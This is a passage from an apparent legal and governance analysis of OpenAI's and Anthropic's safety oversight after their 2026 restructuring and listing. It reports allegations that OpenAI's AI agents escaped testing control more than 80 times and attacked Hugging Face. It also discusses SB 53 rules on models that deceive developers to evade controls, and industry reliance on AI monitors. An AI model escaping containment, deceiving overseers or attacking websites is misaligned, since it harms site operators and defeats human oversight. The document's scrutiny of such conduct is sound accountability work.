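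A more serious gap was that the framework did not specify safeguards for models that reach the "critical" level of a dangerous capability, because OpenAI meant to add them before any model reached that level. In August 2026 OpenAI made a preliminary finding that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have critical cyber capabilities. It therefore had to choose safeguards after it had built the model, including isolated testing, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model.

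OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing, which is what a safety framework is supposed to make a company do. On 18 August it promised new safeguards, a revised framework and slower training in the meantime. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run. Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had still not updated the framework to cover critical models.

The order matters because people who set a safety rule after building the model already have a reason to want the model to pass. The SSC can require safeguards, so it could have insisted on a finished framework before the restart. Neither OpenAI nor the committee has said whether it considered this.

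### Who does the overseeing

The Foundation is entitled to whatever staff it reasonably needs from the PBC, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone employed to support the Foundation's oversight of the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and they work on grants and general operations. As of September, the Foundation still had no chief executive.

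The committee may be borrowing staff from the PBC without announcing it. That would be better than having no staff, but the committee would then rely on colleagues of the people whose work it reviews.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so critics may be reading too much into his answer. The description is still odd, because the nonprofit has a committee that can stop a release.

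OpenAI did meet the condition on nonprofit-only directors. On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He and Kolter are the two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) calls the appointment last-minute and suggests it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The report was written by advocates who had complained about the board in May to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

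The complaint about timing is weak, since the deadline was about seven weeks away and Christiano knows far more about the risks than most corporate directors do. A stronger complaint is that nine of the Foundation's 11 current board members also sit on the PBC's board. Kolter and Christiano can ask awkward questions, but they would need four of the other nine to win a vote.

Two of those nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature on its website. The *Report Card* also cites evidence from the Musk trial about a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreements. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally owned shares in Cerebras, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The deal may have been good for OpenAI, but Not For Private Gain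 notes that the company has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy or confirmed that the required committees of independent directors exist.

### The annual report

If the year runs from the restructuring, the PBC's first public report on its progress toward the mission was due in late October 2026. None had appeared by September, and a search in early December found none. However, OpenAI could have published the report under an unexpected title or could be counting the year differently.

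Not For Private Gain had listed eight subjects for the report to cover, including what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision, what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face attack, what staff it has, and whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Most are facts OpenAI could supply in a few pages, and several would show whether the conditions are working.

OpenAI cannot plead ignorance of the requirement, as some small benefit corporations could, because its nonprofit signed a contract containing it.

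### California's lawsuit

Bonta was investigating the Hugging Face attack by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". On 16 November he filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others he has not yet named.

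The title page of California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint lists two legal grounds. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but deliberately removed safeguards during experiments and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

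The second ground is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community's health, safety or use of property. California officials have applied it to products as well as places. In 2017 an appeals court upheld much of an order requiring former lead paint makers to pay for dealing with the paint in older homes. Applying the doctrine to an AI company's internal tests would be new, and Bonta will have to show a danger to the public that continues beyond a single weekend.

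California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The state is also seeking civil penalties, which the Unfair Competition Law caps at $2,500 per violation. If the court counted only the 80 losses of control, each defendant would owe at most $200,000. It could instead count each misleading statement or each customer who relied on one, which would produce a far larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more than a penalty of either size.

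Neither claim depends on the restructuring agreements. Bonta could have brought both against Google, or against an OpenAI that had never been a charity. The title page does not list a claim for breach of the memorandum, although the memorandum sends disputes to the same San Francisco court. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the memorandum, the mission or the SSC.

Some of Bonta's allegations still come very close to the conditions. He blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If OpenAI's directors had made safety decisions on that basis, they would have broken the mission-only clause. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he has to prove what OpenAI did and what it told people, but not what any director was thinking.

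He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The memorandum separately entitles his office to timely information about OpenAI's operations and to regular meetings with its leaders. If the allegation is true, OpenAI may also have broken the condition on information, which was supposed to be one of the state's main gains from the deal.

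Bonta does not appear to have explained why he chose these laws. The memorandum is a contract with the nonprofit alone, and a court would normally enforce it by ordering the nonprofit to keep its promises. The Unfair Competition Law, by contrast, applies directly to the PBC and carries penalties. A claim under the memorandum would also raise questions about why he approved the restructuring, though he could still add such a claim later. Naming the Foundation as a defendant reflects its control of the company, but any penalty it pays would come out of charitable assets.

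Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, adds that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October. If the dates are right, this was another decision the SSC should at least have known about. The committee's role in it is not public.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said it would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

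Pusateri has a point about the other labs, but the deception claim concerns what OpenAI itself promised. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing. If that is normal in the industry, a court may find it harder to call OpenAI's conduct unusual, but it may also decide that the whole industry's practice is unfair.

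On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors could scrutinize OpenAI's technical work more closely than a few part-time directors can. But the arrangement is OpenAI's own pilot, and the assessors have no power to stop a release.

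### What SB 53 penalizes

California also has a law written for AI developers, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any important change. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them.

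As enacted, the law lets only the attorney general seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A developer, whatever its legal form, can face a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a critical incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The law does not penalize a developer for causing harm, or for writing a weak framework as long as it covers the required subjects.

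The reporting duty may not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This category might apply because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty, but a lawyer could argue either side.

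The duty to follow a published framework has a different problem. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and with the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reach a critical capability level | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
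| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Who judges risks and safeguards | An internal Safety Advisory Group | No such assignment |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

Because the law penalizes broken promises, developers have a reason to promise less in their frameworks, whether or not that was OpenAI's motive. The last row matters most here because OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If the newer document mostly omits internal use, Bonta could question whether it complies with the law.

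He could also use the ban on misleading statements, since the assurances he calls deceptive concern how OpenAI controls dangerous models. The title page of his complaint does not list SB 53. He may be able to bring in a breach of SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, which covers "unlawful" practices, but a single violation under SB 53 itself could cost OpenAI 400 times as much as one under the Unfair Competition Law.

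After the attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to support adding shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Mandatory audits would deal with the main problem in this case, which is that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer is following its own rules until something goes wrong.

### The suit by Public Citizen and others

Four days before Bonta sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed their own case in the same court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, the two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX companies. The plaintiffs argue that the developers' own leaders have warned of catastrophe, that none of the companies has a realistic plan to prevent it, and that they "must be stopped". LAist's *Advocacy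 groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the aim as halting further development.

The plaintiffs treat Anthropic and OpenAI, which have benefit status, the same as three companies that don't. Their evidence against Anthropic includes a warning, quoted from the filing for its stock market listing, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also co-wrote Not For Private Gain's audit of OpenAI, so he certainly knew about the restructuring agreements, but he could not have sued to enforce them because only the attorneys general can do that.

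This case faces harder obstacles than Bonta's. A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice, which may help the nonprofits. They must also persuade a judge to freeze a whole industry under a statute about business practices. A court could much more easily grant Bonta's request for better safeguards at one company.

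### Legal tools used and unused

| Tool | Who can use it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | SSC | Two formal requests, dates unknown |
| Approval right over other safety decisions | SSC | None public |
| Removing directors of the PBC | Foundation | None public |
| Enforcing the restructuring agreements in court | Attorneys general | None known; not listed among California's claims |
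| Suing over the balancing duty or the mission-only clause | Stockholders | None known |
| Penalties under SB 53 | California's attorney general | Not listed among California's claims |
| Unfair competition and public nuisance law | California's attorney general | Lawsuit of 16 November |
| Unfair competition law | Private groups | Lawsuit of 12 November |

The two lawsuits rely on laws that apply to companies of every kind. Other officials have used general powers too. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October under consumer protection law, according to the *Report Card*. A group of state attorneys general has pressed OpenAI for information about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

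The lack of public information about the conditions could be misleading, because much of what happens under them is private. The SSC may have blocked risky tests, and Bonta may have used his regular meetings to force changes. The complaint makes the second less likely, since officials who were getting good answers in meetings would have had little reason to complain about the subpoenas.

It is also early, since no one had much reason to enforce the agreements before July, and a lawsuit over directors' reasons would need documents that Bonta says he has not received. His current case may produce them, because each side can demand the other's records. If the minutes show directors weighing a launch date against a safety warning, he could add a claim under the memorandum. If they show that nobody told the directors anything, the mission-only clause would help him little, and he would have more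 reason to ask for a rule on what staff must report.

The annual report requirement would be simpler to enforce. If OpenAI has not published a report, either attorney general could demand one without proving anyone's motives or waiting for the lawsuit to finish.

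## Who controls Anthropic's mission after its stock market listing

Anthropic wrote its own safeguards, and no attorney general could attach conditions to its structure because it was never a charity. The company revised some of the safeguards shortly before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The safeguards now consist of the purpose clause in its charter, a trust that elects directors, and a single share that gives the seven co-founders a majority in most stockholder votes.

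The purpose clause dates from 2021, but its wording has changed. The original committed Anthropic to developing advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), who read charter documents that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. Later versions refer to the long-term benefit of humanity instead. The newer wording suits a cautious board slightly better, because almost any useful product is a technological improvement, while "long-term" gives directors a reason to hold a product back. Neither version would help a judge much, and the edit shows that whoever controls a charter can change its purpose.

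### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Benefit status requires directors to balance profit against the mission, but it leaves the choice of directors to stockholders. Anthropic set up the trust to change that. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to have suitable "accountability and incentives" when their decisions could affect people far beyond the company. When Anthropic closed a funding round in 2023, it created a special class of stock, Class T, for the trust alone.

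*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the company's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the trust as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. The trustees manage it to achieve a goal rather than to benefit particular people. Unlike an ordinary trust, it therefore has no beneficiaries with a personal reason to complain if the trustees do nothing. The trustees at first elected one of five directors, and the number they elected rose in stages as time passed or the company raised more money.

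The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Trustees have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was empty.

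Critics doubt that the trustees are independent enough or know enough about AI. The founders helped pick the first trustees, who then chose their successors. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He allows that the founders' involvement could also help preserve the mission, since they presumably chose people who believed in it.

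*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that he was lenient with the company beforehand. But the rule against financial interests is much weaker if a trustee can move into a well-paid job at the company he was overseeing. A waiting period of a few years would fix that with little downside.

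Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic names it first among the fields the trust is supposed to cover. Trustees can choose sensible directors without being able to read an evaluation report, but they need to recognise when a director is failing at the safety part of the job, and at least one specialist would help with that.

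### Five classes of shares

The prospectus, which is the main part of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
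| T | The trust (one share) | Most of the board seats | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' 50.1% of the general vote never shrinks when Anthropic issues more Class A shares. Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Together these shares are roughly a tenth of the company, so in practice the founders have a little more than 50.1% of the general vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

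All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. If they do, they will own about 2% of the company but still control the general vote. A founder keeps a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98% of his or her stock.

### The seven board seats

According to Ortutay's reading of the filing, the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors on its own. The other stockholders, in practice the founders, elect another three, two of whom are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that person, and Ortutay expects the founders to control the committee. News reports usually say that the trust elects four directors and everyone else elects three, which is nearly right but omits the committee's role.

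Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires a committee like this to be independent. It makes an exception for a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of the board. Anthropic used the exception to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can frustrate the trust.

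Suppose the trustees decided Anthropic should stop training a dangerous model and the founders disagreed. The trust could replace its three directors with people who shared its view, but if the seventh director sided with the founders, it would still lose by four votes to three. It could not remove that director without the committee's consent. The founders can also be sure of only three votes, so they would need the support of either the seventh director or one of the trust's directors.

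The trust can keep the seventh seat empty by nominating nobody, and the committee can do so by refusing consent. An empty seat probably favours the founders. Under the charter in force in October, before the listing, the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The board then had six members, because Jay Kreps had resigned in May and the trust had not yet replaced him. If the tie-break rule survived the listing, leaving the seat vacant gives Dario Amodei, the chief executive, a tie-breaking vote.

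Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust can hold the company to account only up to a point. The trustees cannot make the directors' everyday decisions, so if they disagree with one, they must go to the trouble of removing directors, and "they may not be able to remove a majority". Under Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. The claim that it can stop decisions seems too strong unless it means acting through the directors.

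The trust receives advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives it time to speak to its directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself. Frazier saw no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring management to defer even to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

### Overruling the trust

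Anthropic has long had provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called them "failsafe", as AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* recounts. In late 2025, using them took either 85% of the voting stock or a combination of 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the shares from an early funding round, and 75% of the other investors' voting shares. The founders still needed investors' support to use the second option.

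By October 2026 the charter itself no longer contained such a route, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's agreement. The trust agreement was not public at that time, but loops inferred that it must contain any way of dismantling the trust and urged Anthropic to publish it, along with a voting agreement that might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E shares exist for limited votes like this one. Employees seem to have replaced outside investors in this process.

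How much protection this gives depends on how large a majority of employees is required and on what motivates them. Many people join Anthropic because of its mission, and a founder who wanted to abandon it would have to ask them openly. But employees who hold stock or options also gain when the share price rises, whereas trustees do not. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board, which was meant to guard the company's mission, brought back Sam Altman. If Anthropic's trustees removed a popular chief executive's allies from the board, the founders would probably have a lot of employee support.

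### When the founders leave

The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, and a majority of the LLC's members decides how to vote it. If they cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. A 60–40 split among public stockholders would then be a 60–40 split overall, so the public stockholders would decide the outcome.

A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed "for cause", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reposted Reuters report. The Class F share ceases to exist once there have been fewer than three members for 90 days. With three founders left, two would be a majority, so two people could direct 50.1% of the votes in a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Reuters also mentions the founders' "successors" when describing this count,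 so the share could outlast some of the founders.

After that, Class A stockholders will control the general vote. The board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need at least two annual elections to replace most of it. Because the trust's share has no expiry date, the trust should become the strongest single force in the company. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic at that stage, which makes its choice of trustees over the next decade more important than its present influence suggests.

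### Who could remove the purpose clause

By default, removing the clause requires a board proposal and then a majority of the votes. At Anthropic, the founders can supply that majority with one share. But the proposal needs the support of four directors and the founders choose only three, so they would have to persuade the seventh director or one of the trust's directors.

Public stockholders cannot delete the mission clause. Class A holders other than the founders would together have less than 49.9% of the votes, and stockholders cannot propose a charter amendment without the board. The clause is therefore safer from outside investors than the one at Allbirds, where the holders of one class of shares could approve the change alone and the board was eager to propose it.

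The directors elected by the trust are the founders' main obstacle, so the power to overrule the trust matters a great deal. With the employees' help, the founders could weaken the trust, then elect a friendlier board, then delete the clause. Anthropic's charter may also require more than the default. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties, and Popular AI says the employees' Class E shares carry votes on specified protections. If so, employees may be able to veto some changes as well as help with others.

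In any case, the founders have little need to delete the clause, because it is so vague that a board could cite it to justify speeding up AI development, a decision that would not require a stockholder vote.

### Who could sue

The listing cut the stake that stockholders need to sue over the balancing duty from 2% of the shares to $2 million. Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion in October, and 2% of that is $30 billion, or 15,000 times the new minimum. At the offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares.

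The old 2% threshold for suing excluded almost everyone. Even a co-founder with 240 million shares would own less than 2% of the company today. Amazon, with 14.6% of the stock after the listing, and Google, with 13.4%, are among the outside holders who clear it easily. Their shares have no votes, but the statute counts shares owned. Both companies make money by supplying Anthropic with computing power, so neither seems likely to sue to make it slow down.

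The trust probably cannot sue over the balancing duty either. Its single share cannot be sold and carries no claim on profits, so it is unlikely to count as the 2% of the company or $2 million of stock needed to sue. The trustees have to rely on their power to replace directors.

The new threshold is low enough for campaigners to meet. A hundred people with $20,000 of stock each could sue together, or a small foundation could sue alone. The listing also weakens one of the main reasons shareholders of ordinary benefit corporations don't sue, which is that winning costs them money. If a court ordered Anthropic to spend $1 billion on safety, a shareholder with $2 million of stock in a $1.5 trillion company would bear about $1,300 of it, far less than her legal bills.

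She would still probably lose, because the sound-judgment test protects almost any informed board. Anthropic's directors can discuss the risks and keep minutes to show that they were informed. They can also nearly always find a sensible person who thinks releasing a model was better for humanity than leaving the field to a less careful rival.

An investor who sued Anthropic for being too careful would fail for the same reasons, and also because Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that its decisions might conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of Class A stock.

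Suits under federal securities law are more promising, because stockholders can win damages if a company misled them. If Anthropic described its safety practices inaccurately in the prospectus and the share price fell when the truth came out, lawyers would compete for the case. Such suits don't depend on benefit status, and Google's stockholders could bring the same kind of claim. Still, the threat of a suit could do more than the balancing duty to keep Anthropic's statements about safety accurate.

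### What reports Anthropic owes

Delaware law requires Anthropic to send its stockholders a statement on public benefit every two years, but not to publish it. One advantage of the listing is that anyone can now become a stockholder by buying one share, so a statement sent to all stockholders will not stay private for long.

The board still chooses how to measure the benefit, and that may be the harder problem. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people in the "Silicon Valley bubble" really think their work is good for humanity and might not ask the right questions about how to measure its benefit. A statement that counted users and scientific discoveries would be easy to write but reveal little about risk.

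Securities law requires much more frequent reports, but they cover finances and risks to investors. Gadinis thinks the publicity could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure, because "a lot of people are going to be asking questions" and the company will want to earn investors' trust by answering. He is probably right that the company will disclose a lot, but investors tend to ask about what could hurt the company, and the mission is mostly about harm to other people.

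OpenAI has to publish a report on its mission every year and meet the attorneys general regularly. Anthropic has to do neither. The trust does not have to file anything publicly, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the trustees had objected to a decision and lost, or had never objected. A short annual letter from the trustees, listing the directors they appointed and why, would take almost no effort.

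### The case for the founders and the case against

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". All seven left OpenAI together in 2020 and are still at Anthropic. The company also cites products it held back or chose not to build, though such decisions need closer study than a prospectus gives them. Sharing power among seven people is safer than leaving it with one, as at SpaceX, where Elon Musk alone has more than 80% of the votes.

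The pledges also help the argument. At $83 a share, 240 million shares are worth almost $20 billion. A founder who gives away 80% keeps about $4 billion and gains only a fifth as much from any further rise in the price. He still has a lot of money depending on the share price, but he is in a better position than most founders put themselves in.

Popular AI objects that a small group will decide questions of safety, access and acceptable use for years, and that neither buying shares nor paying for Claude gives anyone else a say. Anthropic accepts the point about shares, warning in its filing, which Lichtenberg quotes, that buyers of Class A shares will usually have no influence on the outcome of stockholder votes. The listing and a private sale alongside it still raised nearly $120 billion. Founder control is also no longer unusual. Lichtenberg cites a count showing that 15 of the 31 technology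 companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

The founders' case depends on outside stockholders pushing for profit and against safety. Usually they would, but Reuters gives a counterexample in the same report on Anthropic's plans. Shareholders raised concerns about children's safety at the annual meetings of Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares. Meta resisted for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve them. Like Meta's shareholders, Anthropic's stockholders could one day want more caution than the founders do and have as little chance of winning a vote.

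The founders' own attitude to safety is also debatable, which may matter because the governance design relies on them so heavily. Mowshowitz, who is broadly sympathetic to the mission, read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce them. His reading is useful but weak evidence about what the founders would do, because companies have good legal reasons to sound ordinary in a prospectus.

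### Pressure from companies without votes

Besides votes, Anthropic's need for money is another source of influence over it. The company has committed to pay roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of that is due in the year from 30 September 2026, according to Zinner. It kept about $117 billion from the listing, which is more than enough for that first year. The rest of the money it owes has to come from revenue or new investors.

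Many of the suppliers are also stockholders or lenders. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of stock at the listing and has offered to lend Anthropic money for its payments, at 9% interest by Rijo's account. Zinner reports that Google still had $10 billion of financing to provide after the listing, subject to conditions, but notes that having such rights does not prove a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

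They could matter anyway. If the board delayed a major model for a year, revenue would fall short, Anthropic might not receive some of Google's money, and it would still have to pay for data centres. The directors elected by the trust would face the same financial pressure as the founders' directors, because the share structure doesn't release the company from commitments it has already signed.

### What benefit status adds

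Much of this structure has nothing to do with being a PBC. An ordinary Delaware company could give a special share to a trust or to its founders, and could stagger its board:

| Feature | Where it comes from | Open to an ordinary Delaware company? |
|---|---|---|
| Directors can treat the public benefit as an end in itself | Benefit status | No |
| Directors who have decided to sell can prefer a safer buyer to a richer one | Benefit status | No |
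| Stockholders can sue over the balance and must receive a statement on it | Benefit status | No, unless it wrote something similar into its charter |
| The trust elects three directors and nominates a fourth | Class T share | Yes |
| The founders elect three directors and decide general votes | Class F share | Yes |
| Staggered terms after the founders leave | Charter | Yes |

The trust makes the purpose clause hard to remove. Without the trust, the founders would elect the whole board and could delete the clause and end Anthropic's benefit status whenever they liked, as Musk could at xAI.

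Without benefit status, the trust would lose some of its value, because the directors it elects would have to justify their decisions by the long-term interests of stockholders, though they often could. The clearest exception is a sale of the company, but Anthropic's size makes a takeover unlikely, and the founders could vote one down.

The Class F share is harder to judge. The trust's directors would already make it difficult for outside investors to change the charter, so the share adds less protection against them than one would expect from its 50.1%. It does stop a hostile investor from winning the other three seats. It also strengthens the founders in any dispute with the trust, which helps the mission only if the founders are right.

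Benefit status would matter most if the other protections failed. Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone not bound by its mission obtains the Class T share, and KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. The founders might also be gone by then. Only stockholders with at least $2 million of shares could then enforce those provisions, and they would have to persuade a court that no sensible person could have approved the directors' actions.

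## Costly safety decisions at Anthropic and its rivals

Benefit status lets a board put safety before revenue. Decisions in which caution is expensive best show whether boards use that freedom, and Anthropic faced several in 2026. In the last week of February, it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than drop two limits on the military use of Claude. The same week, it withdrew a 2023 promise to pause development. In April it kept a model with exceptional hacking abilities off the market, and in October it told investors that it would not slow down alone.

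### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human making the decision. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems.

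The full $200 million contract would have been worth only about 0.6% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Lévesque cites from Anthropic's filings for the first nine months of 2026. The designation was a much bigger threat, because companies that work for the military might have to stop using Claude on that work. Anthropic's executives told a court in March that the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in sales that year. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protections in their contracts.

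The courts have disagreed. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

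Anthropic's dispute with the president and the military is the best evidence so far that a benefit corporation will accept losses to uphold a principle. The company kept its position for months, including while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Little connects that position to the company's legal form. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced and defended the refusal. No public account describes a board vote, an intervention by the Long-Term Benefit Trust or a discussion of the balancing duty. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that benefit status "arguably" came to the forefront during the dispute and could lead some investors to discount the stock. That is a view of how investors might react, not evidence of how Anthropic made the decision. Any discount must have been modest, since the company later raised nearly $120 billion.

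An ordinary company could have done the same. The free speech argument that won in August doesn't depend on having a public benefit in the charter. Under the business judgment rule, an ordinary board could have defended the refusal by pointing to the staff and customers the company might lose by giving in.

The two limits are also narrow. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military use of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the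 final decision.

If Claude did play a part, the families in Minab may be among the people whose interests Anthropic's directors must weigh. There is no public sign that the board discussed the families, and they would have no standing to sue if it had not.

### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

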